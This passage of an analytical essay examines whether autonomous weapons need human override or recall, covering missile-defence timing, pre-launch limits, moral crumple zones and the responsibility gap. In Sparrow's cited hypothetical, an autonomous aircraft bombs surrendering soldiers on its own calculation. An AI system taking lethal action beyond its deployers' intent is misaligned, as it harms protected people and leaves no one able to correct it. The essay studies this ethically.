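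4 + 40 × *p* < 10, or *p* < 15%

If there are five, *p* must be below 2.5%. The attacker does not have to predict the drone's every movement but does need good grounds for believing that *p* is below the limit. Wood partly agrees. He asks whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission, and warns that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and place could endanger large areas.

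His argument can also support recall. He prefers the drone because attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If the army also has a drone with a working video link, an operator could stop it from shooting a cleaner carrying a mop, so the same duty would favour the supervised drone.

Wood also points out that commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available when they decided. A commander who can recall a weapon goes on deciding after launch and has to take account of new information. If the weapon can't be recalled, the commander can't change the decision after launch and so has to think further ahead before making it.

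### A decision to kill that nobody can revise

Leveringhaus has another objection, which would apply even if no civilian were in danger. Soldiers ordered to fire have often declined, sometimes out of pity for an enemy they were allowed to kill. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way with no human involved, nobody can revise the decision to fire.

He concedes that bombing from high altitude already leaves little room for mercy, and that the operator of a supervised weapon may have only a "vanishingly small" chance to override it. He also accepts that saving many lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, because sparing an enemy combatant is not strictly a duty. Under his argument, weapons that cannot be recalled therefore need a stronger justification but are not forbidden. Sparrow goes further in *Robots and respect*. He grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings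 is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but still finds such targeting unethical.

Leveringhaus's more practical worry is how to regain control of a weapon after giving it up, for example an autonomous submarine on the high seas when the war ends. He considers it reckless to use unpredictable weapons in most places where states have recently fought, though perhaps not in very remote ones. He answers the objection that soldiers are unpredictable too by arguing that a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than any one soldier. He also thought in 2022, based on the technology of the time, that machines were unlikely to perform better than people.

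### Defences that leave no time for a veto

Missile defence provides the best argument for doing without a veto. A grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds. Nobody can notice it, judge it and press a button in that time. A ship that first detects a missile 15 kilometres away has 50 seconds if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, but only about 17 if it flies at 900. The operator in the earlier bus example needed 15 seconds to press the control after the alert. If the ship's gun waited that long for a veto, it would have less than two seconds to hit the faster missile.

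If a naval gun fires immediately unless an officer vetoes the shot, the veto doesn't slow it down, but the officer usually can't object in time. To give the officer time, the navy has to delay the shot, and the crew may die as a result.

These defences also have a narrow job. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems* cites a ship's close-in gun as a system that manufacturers can make highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. Wood says anti-missile systems target objects that are hostile by definition. That is true of missiles, but a radar shows only a track, which the software has to classify. In 2003 the Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the Patriot crew fired at it.

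People can make such mistakes too, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. But that crew decided to use force, and a stop button can only prevent it, so the danger of a mistaken stop is that it lets a missile through. The value of a veto on each shot therefore depends on what else is in the sky. Near a busy air route, due care may require the crew to accept more danger and approve each shot. In empty ocean with missiles approaching, a veto would protect hardly anyone.

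Even without a veto, a ship's crew can decide when to switch the gun on, watch it, and switch it off between attacks. This may satisfy the 2021 paper's minimal version of control, but it would not protect the first aircraft that the gun misidentified as a missile.

The case is harder to extend to offensive weapons. Blycha and colleagues note that military systems may operate without communications, act faster than a commander can intervene, and work alongside allies' systems. But an attacker usually has some choice about when to strike and with what, while a ship under attack has to respond at the enemy's pace.

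### Reliable for which job?

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the journal Ethik und Militär, argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability. A rifle that works in a forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who cleans it regularly will get better results than a beginner. The article therefore rejects some critics' view that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use at all. Commanders should instead ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user. Poor reliability for one task or user would be a reason to restrict the weapon's use, but would not support a general ban.

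The article illustrates the point with anti-radiation missiles, which generally lock onto the strongest radio source in view and can't tell a military source from a civilian one. Near a civilian radar, such a missile may "predictably misbehave". If it does, the weapon has worked as designed, and the person who fired it there was negligent.

This is a sound objection to blanket claims about reliability, but it is also a reason to want recall. The article notes that a system that was highly reliable an hour ago can suddenly become unreliable in a sandstorm. If that happens after launch and nobody can call the weapon back, the attack continues even though the commander's assessment is out of date. This becomes more likely the longer the weapon searches.

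In a footnote, the article suggests that a fully autonomous system could permissibly clear an enemy trench with no live human control, if strict limits on time and place confine it to the trench. Artillery crews, after all, may shell the same trench without making new judgements between shots. The comparison works well for civilians if none are in the trench, but less well for soldiers who try to surrender, because a drone with a camera might detect the surrender and a shell cannot.

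Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands, and he ties the standard of care partly to the weapon's sensors. If the standard does depend on the sensors, an army could lower its duties by buying weapons with poorer ones. To prevent this, reviewers would have to ask both what the weapon can detect and what sensors the army could reasonably have fitted.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

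In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) argues that critics apply a double standard. Self-driving cars can also malfunction, be hacked or fail to recognise a person. In city traffic they must deal with unwritten rules, drivers who break the law and police officers who wave cars through red lights, and he doubts that this is easier than telling a uniformed fighter from a civilian. Human error causes over 90% of road accidents, so people hope self-driving cars will prevent them, yet they treat similar weaknesses in weapons as grounds for a ban.

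His best point is that critics should compare machines with the people who now do the job. He admits that only evidence can show whether autonomous weapons or cars would reduce harm.

The comparison is weaker on other points. Dombrovszki expects autonomous weapons to operate only in militarised zones, where failures would probably hurt only combatants. But the drone that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. He also assumes that both sides want fighters to be easy to tell apart from civilians, although fighters sometimes gain by looking like civilians.

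Holding weapons to the same standard as self-driving cars supports the critics on recall. A self-driving car can brake or pull over when something goes wrong, and few people would ride in one that nobody could stop. A munition in flight may have no equally safe way to abandon its task, but the same standard would require one where possible.

### Limits set before launch

Even if nobody can intervene after launch, people can decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where and when. Taddeo and colleagues cite a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC that divides human control over weapons into three aspects: the weapon's parameters of use, its environment, and the interaction between human and machine. Users can set the parameters and choose the environment before launch. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list limits on area and duration, remote deactivation,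 and ways of halting an attack as measures that reduce risk. An army can combine these measures, so setting a time limit does not justify leaving out a radio link that would work.

In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes putting such decisions into an "advance control directive". She models it on the advance care directive, in which people state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. It would cover systems that act too fast for a person to follow, systems so slow that a person's attention drifts, and swarms with too many members to watch.

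Before writing the directive, the people responsible would work with the system in training, trials and simulations. They would slow down a fast cyber defence to examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that weeks of routine didn't hide the few important moments. They would then authorise a set of actions and accept responsibility for them. This makes good use of the time before a mission, when people can deliberate and consult experts.

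Patients, however, decide about their own treatment, while commanders would be deciding about other people's lives. Doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, and patients can usually revoke it while they are still able to decide. Nobody can reinterpret or revoke a commander's instructions to a weapon that is beyond recall. Devitt leaves the legal requirements, prohibitions, operational limits and risk assessment for each weapon to later work. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough.

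### Thirty minutes over an air-defence radar

Suppose an army launches a loitering weapon to find and destroy a mobile air-defence radar. The weapon has no radio link. Its planners allow it to attack only sources whose signals match one type of military radar, inside a square of 10 by 10 kilometres, for 30 minutes. It may attack once.

| Change after launch | What the limits do | What can still go wrong |
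|---|---|---|
| The crew switches off the radar and drives away | The target limit prevents an attack, since there is no signal | The weapon may attack the last known position, unless its designers ruled that out |
| A civilian radar starts transmitting | The target limit helps if the signals are clearly different | A crude seeker may choose the strongest signal |
| Civilians gather beside the radar | The time limit leaves less time for this to happen | The weapon attacks as planned |
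| The crew surrenders | The target limit helps if the crew switches off the radar | The weapon attacks if the radar is still running |
| Friendly troops capture the radar | The same | The weapon attacks its own side |
| A ceasefire begins after 12 minutes | The time limit ends the search 18 minutes later | The weapon can break the ceasefire until then |
| The weapon mistakes another object for the radar | The area and the single attack limit the damage | One wrong attack |

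The limits give some protection to crews who surrender. As Wood explains the law, people who surrender must clearly express their intention to do so and stop fighting. A surrendering crew would therefore have good reason to turn off the radar, and the weapon would then lose its target without needing to detect a white flag. But a wounded crew may be unable to turn the radar off, or may have surrendered to infantry who left it running. The law protects people whom an attacker should recognise as out of the fight. Nobody could recognise them from the radar's signal, so the attack might be lawful, even though an operator with video might have spared them.

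Civilian arrivals are the largest gap, because a radio-signal sensor cannot detect people on foot. With one arrival every two hours, as before, the chance that civilians arrive during the search is 22%. Cutting the search to ten minutes reduces it to 8%.

The army could cover the same half-hour with three ten-minute flights and check the area before each. If civilians arrived during the first flight, the army might see them in time to cancel the second. Separate launches would restore some of the benefit of recall, but the army would need more weapons or return flights, and a way to see the area.

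Where the weapon is used matters even more. If the radar stands on a hill far from any house or road, the chance of civilians arriving may be close to zero, and using the weapon may be as easy to justify as firing an artillery shell. But if the radar is on a lorry in a town, none of the four limits deals with the main danger. In that case the army should use a weapon with video and a working abort command, or wait for the lorry to leave.

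Planners can test the decision to launch by assuming that the weapon strikes in the thirtieth minute and asking who might be beside the radar by then. If they don't know, they have not yet taken due care and should not launch the weapon.

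## Does the power to override make someone responsible?

Even when planners take due care, a weapon may kill people nobody meant it to kill. Someone should answer for those deaths. The obvious candidate is the person with the power to override the weapon, though that person may have had no real chance to use it.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to blame any human for it. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has made no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

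Sparrow considers who could be charged in the pilot's place. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The more the aircraft learns from experience, the less the programmers can predict or control what it does. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as a gunner accepts that a shell may land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for its choice. Nobody can punish the machine itself, because it cannot suffer.

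He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but have too little moral understanding to be blamed themselves.

The gap matters to Sparrow because he thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that killing enemies without this accountability treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically causes deaths nobody can answer for.

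Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. It concerns machines with something like beliefs and desires of their own, and he says that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical questions. The drone that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was probably far simpler than the machines he has in mind, so on his view whoever sent it would probably have to answer for the three deaths, as a gunner would.

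### Three operators and one bus

One way to close the responsibility gap is to give someone an override and make that person responsible for whatever they fail to stop. The law does something similar with commanders. They can be guilty of crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish, but only if they had effective control and knew, or should have known, about the crimes.

Suppose three operators each supervise a munition that is about to hit a bus full of families, as in the earlier example.

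One operator has live video, a working abort command and two minutes to stop the attack. This operator sees the families on the bus, has the authority to abort and does nothing. The operator is responsible for the deaths, even though software chose the target.

Another operator has ten seconds and a screen with no video, only a red marker labelled "troop carrier, 94%" and an abort button. This operator has time to press the button but would be guessing, because nothing on the screen suggests a mistake. An operator who aborted every attack that looked like this would also stop the justified ones. It would be unfair to blame the operator for these deaths, but it may be fair to blame them for not raising the problem with the screen during months of training.

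The last operator sees the families and presses "abort" at once, but jamming blocks the command. This operator did everything possible to stop the attack, so any blame belongs to whoever sent the munition into a jammed area or decided that it should continue without a link. If the same operator launched it knowing about the jamming, they may be to blame for the launch, but not for failing to stop the attack.

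An override therefore makes someone responsible for not stopping an attack only if it works and the person has the time and information to use it well. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) draws similar distinctions among weapons that attack unless a human overrides them. Some wait long enough for people to make an informed judgement about every target, while others face too many attackers at once for anyone to judge each one. If a squadron of crewed aircraft attacks a warship far from any civilians, the ship's commander can still decide whether to start the automatic defence and when to stop it. The commander is responsible for those decisions without having to judge every shot.

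Miller's hardest case is a single attacker, such as a suicide bomber about to destroy much of a city. An operator could physically override the weapon's automatic response, which may kill civilians nearby, but has no time for a reasoned judgement. He thinks using the weapon could still be justified, and that the commanders who decided to deploy it would be responsible. The operator with ten seconds and a bare screen is in a similar position, but no city is at stake, so the army has a much weaker excuse for putting the operator in it.

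Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval for every use of lethal force would avoid his problem for a while. He doubted that the requirement would last, because combat would become too fast, enemies would attack the radio links, and weapons that needed no supervision would have the advantage. If he is right, more operators will have too little time or no link to override a weapon.

### The moral crumple zone

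Investigators and journalists may blame such operators anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error". But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the pipe problem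 that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated the readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

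She calls this more than scapegoating because the rules can determine in advance who gets the blame. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the aircraft crashes after such a handover, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

People in a crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. But the driver may have been watching a television programme, so she could deserve some of the blame, though less than she received.

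Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already found the software error. Elish infers that operators are more likely to become crumple zones when an accident gets immediate publicity and they seemed to have a chance to prevent it.

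She chose these few civilian accidents to illustrate an idea, so they are not evidence of how common the pattern is. But the Patriot shootdown of a US Navy jet resembles them, since Hawley thought the Army board had judged the tactical director with hindsight.

An override that can't be used in practice can be worse than none. In the case of the operator with ten seconds, the munition's log would show that an abort command was available and nobody used it. An investigator who read only the log would probably conclude that the operator had made a mistake, and the army would leave the operator's screen unchanged. Without an abort button, the investigator would have had to examine the decision to launch.

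An armed force may also have a reason to keep an override that operators can rarely use in practice. The American directive on autonomous weapons exempts some defensive systems from senior review if a supervising operator can override them. Such an override might therefore make a weapon easier to approve, and the operator might then take the blame when the weapon fails.

### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard address the gap by asking what someone would have to accept before using an autonomous weapon, whether or not anyone can stop it later. They start from four conditions that traditional ethics sets for blaming or praising a person for an effect.

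1. Intention: the person meant to bring about the effect.
2. Causality: the person's decision or action caused it.
3. Consequence: the person understood what the effects would be and their moral value.
4. Choice: the person was free to act differently.

They set the fourth aside because it concerns free will in general, and argue that unpredictable AI undermines the other three. Intention is missing if the system does something that none of its makers or users meant it to do. It can also be missing when many people each make part of the decision. One team might supply pictures of buses, another might set the level of confidence needed for an attack, and an officer might choose the search area. Each choice could be harmless by itself, but together they could kill a busload of families.

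The consequence condition fails because people cannot weigh effects they cannot foresee. Even a very reliable machine can be unpredictable in this sense. If a drone maps a tunnel network, its operators cannot know what it will do inside because they do not know what it will find.

Their case against causality is weaker. They point out that someone can intend to cause one thing, which then causes another they didn't intend. This again seems to show a lack of intention rather than of causality, since the decision to launch is still one of the causes of the deaths.

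Their solution is for those who knowingly design, develop or use the weapon to agree in advance to take the blame for whatever happens. These people also do everything they can to prevent harm and admit that they cannot foresee everything the weapon will do. In this "moral gambit", which also appears in Taddeo's book, they bet that the weapon will not do anything terrible.

Nobody may order a person to take the gambit, and holding a rank or job does not amount to taking it. The usual grounds for blame, intention and foresight, are missing, so the person's informed agreement has to replace them. An army that imposed the responsibility would only be choosing a scapegoat in advance. An officer who has no choice about using the weapon therefore cannot take the gambit.

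In an earlier, similar proposal, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggested that someone of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever a military robot did. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this person would be responsible mainly because of their office and might know little about the weapon. The gambit instead requires knowledge and personal acceptance of responsibility from everyone who knowingly takes part.

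Both proposals answer part of Sparrow's complaint, because blaming an informed volunteer is less unfair than blaming an officer who never agreed. But it is hard to be sure that anyone in an army has freely agreed to take the blame. An officer may fear that declining will hurt their chances of promotion, or may accept while expecting never to face the consequences.

### Why they reject it for lethal weapons

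Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal autonomous weapons. They classify a weapon by its purpose rather than its effects. Lethal weapons are meant to kill or permanently injure people, while non-lethal weapons are meant to temporarily incapacitate people or damage objects. The air base's anti-drone system is therefore non-lethal, even though it could shoot down a light aircraft and kill the pilot. For this reason, they also require its users to reduce the risk of unintended deaths to the lowest possible level, but they leave the question of what level is acceptable for later work.

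People who take the gambit with lethal weapons risk other people's lives. The principle of distinction forbids risking civilians' lives this way, because an attacker may not rely on a weapon that selects people to kill unpredictably.

Combatants are a harder case, since many just war theorists think combatants give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that combatants give it up only on the understanding that enemies will kill them deliberately and out of military necessity, not carelessly or because someone took a chance on a machine and it went wrong. Taddeo and Blanchard can imagine an exception if a nation's survival were at stake, but they consider it implausible.

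For non-lethal weapons, they make eight recommendations.

1. Buy systems whose workings people can follow directly, because an explanation added afterwards may be inaccurate.
2. Assess how predictably the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, and improve it where necessary.
3. Make sure the people who decide on its use understand the technology and the place where they will use it.
4. Give them the records of how suppliers developed the weapon and how the institution bought it.
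5. Justify each decision to use or not use it through an analysis of risks and benefits and the principle of necessity.
6. Take measures to prevent deaths, such as assessing the area and adding a remote switch.
7. Set up a process to identify mistakes and compensate for them.
8. Audit the weapon and the way the institution buys and deploys it.

The fifth recommendation repeats the first half of "justified and overridable uses", including the duty to justify a refusal, but no recommendation covers the second half. A remote switch appears only as one example of how to prevent deaths, not as the source of anyone's responsibility. The switch improves the odds of the bet, but people accept responsibility before the weapon is in use. Even without the gambit, an operator who sees families on a bus and ignores a working switch would still be to blame in the ordinary way.

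### How large is the gamble?

Soldiers already take unpredictable risks with other people's lives. A crew may lawfully fire a shell that could land on a house, if they have taken enough care. If that is permissible, it is unclear why the same risk from an autonomous weapon should not be. Taddeo and Blanchard say that the gambit is about accepting responsibility for everything the weapon might do, not about joining an operation with an uncertain outcome. But accepting responsibility does little for the people in the house, who face the same danger either way.

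A better answer is that gunners know roughly how their shells scatter, so they can keep a safe distance from the house. An autonomous munition that has made no wrong attacks in 100 realistic tests could still have an error rate as high as 3%. By the arithmetic used for the test-range equipment, lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a wrong attack. The munition would then start to be comparable to a shell, provided that the tests resemble the battlefield. Taddeo and Blanchard doubt that testers can ever cover enough of the situations a weapon might encounter.

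They reject lethal autonomous weapons "insofar as" these are unpredictable in choosing and attacking human targets, so their conclusion depends on how unpredictable a particular weapon is. Miller argues that the unpredictability may be acceptable if the weapon cannot learn during a mission, has a small warhead and a short range, and operates where there are no civilians. Although such a weapon would still be lethal, using it would be a much smaller gamble.

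### Blame for commanders, and for everyone

Taddeo and colleagues' 2021 paper on military AI combines two ways of assigning responsibility. In the approach they call linear, responsibility follows the chain of command. Decision-makers are responsible for unwanted results, including failures nobody predicted, but only if they knew enough about how the system works, how it might fail and how much control it needs. Under this approach, having an override adds to an operator's responsibility only if the operator has the training and information to use it.

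Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also disagrees with Sparrow, arguing that the chain of command can solve the problem. Developers and commanders would share the blame according to what each contributed. Taddeo and Blanchard, in their work on the gambit, were more sceptical about relying on rank, noting that a junior officer may know the weapon and the area better than a general, and that details tend to get lost on their way up the chain of command.

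The radial approach applies to harm that nobody intended and that results from many harmless decisions. Everyone in the network that produced the harm is fully responsible, whether or not they were careless. Taddeo and colleagues compare this to strict liability in law, but its purpose is to make everyone more careful, not to distribute punishment. In the bus example, the operator who had ten seconds and the operator whose link failed would share responsibility with the people who supplied the screen and the radio. Their responsibility would not depend on the override, but its failure would give all of them a reason to improve it.

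This may be good for safety, but it would probably not satisfy the families, because they would still have no one to blame if everyone is responsible and nobody is at fault.

### Control without a button

An override also matters less if control does not depend on a person's ability to intervene. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that people can always trace what the system does back to at least one person who helped design or operate it and who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

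A stop button is neither enough to meet these conditions nor always necessary. The munition with the bare screen has one, but it flies on when civilians board the bus, and its operator does not know enough to correct it. A munition without a radio link could meet both conditions, even though nobody could call it back, if it detected civilians and broke off its attack under limits set by an officer who understood how it would behave.

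The difficulty is building a machine that responds to moral reasons. Miller argues that software can respond only to physical stand-ins for them, such as the colour of a uniform or the outline of a rifle. These stand-ins fail in situations the designers did not foresee, such as when soldiers in uniform carry children out of a burning school. A well-informed person with an abort command could respond to the moral reason itself. So even on this account, an override can be worth having for cases the designers missed.

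### Responsibility that begins with the makers

Some philosophers doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap. Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, disagree about whether anyone should design weapons at all, but both hold designers responsible for some of the harm their weapons do. Galliott thinks people often overstretch the conditions for responsibility. In his view, a designer who makes a weapon for killing knows that its software may be imperfect, and so keeps some responsibility even if the weapon goes out of control. Forge holds designers responsible for providing a means to kill, but not for every death it causes, since that would make Mikhail Kalashnikov responsible for millions of deaths.

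Galliott also wants manufacturers to take responsibility before anything goes wrong, because they have the knowledge and resources to anticipate harm. Governments should share that responsibility by setting the rules and strengthening legal reviews of new weapons. On this view, makers owe a working override to the operator and to the people the weapon might hit. A maker who supplied a bare screen could not escape blame just because the screen had an abort button.

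Miller likewise thinks there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility, because leaders who deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are responsible if it does harm. Sparrow could answer that they are responsible for taking a risk, but not for a particular killing. A commander who recklessly launches Sparrow's imaginary aircraft has done something seriously wrong, but did not decide to bomb surrendering soldiers. A gap remains if the victims are owed someone who is responsible for choosing to kill them, but not if it is enough that someone is responsible for wrongly exposing them to danger. Existing practice mostly requires only the latter, as when a shell goes astray.

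Miller argues that responsibility in war is usually joint. He describes a drone strike on a man laying a roadside bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. Miller thinks a machine can do some of these jobs but cannot share the responsibility, so he wants institutions to divide it among people in advance. Each role would have defined duties and penalties, and in serious cases the institution could be criminally liable.

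On this account, an override is valuable if it belongs to a role that someone can perform. Miller wants operators to be able to shut the weapon down or take control of it, and to be no worse off after a shutdown than before they switched it on. That last condition may not hold for a ship's crew in the middle of a missile attack. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. But armies have reasons to do so, because an enemy may jam their communications or locate their transmitters.

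Before launching the munition that might hit the bus, an army that followed this approach would name the people responsible for the radio link, what the screen shows, and how many munitions one operator has to watch. If the operator with ten seconds failed to stop the attack, the investigation would begin with whoever approved the screen.
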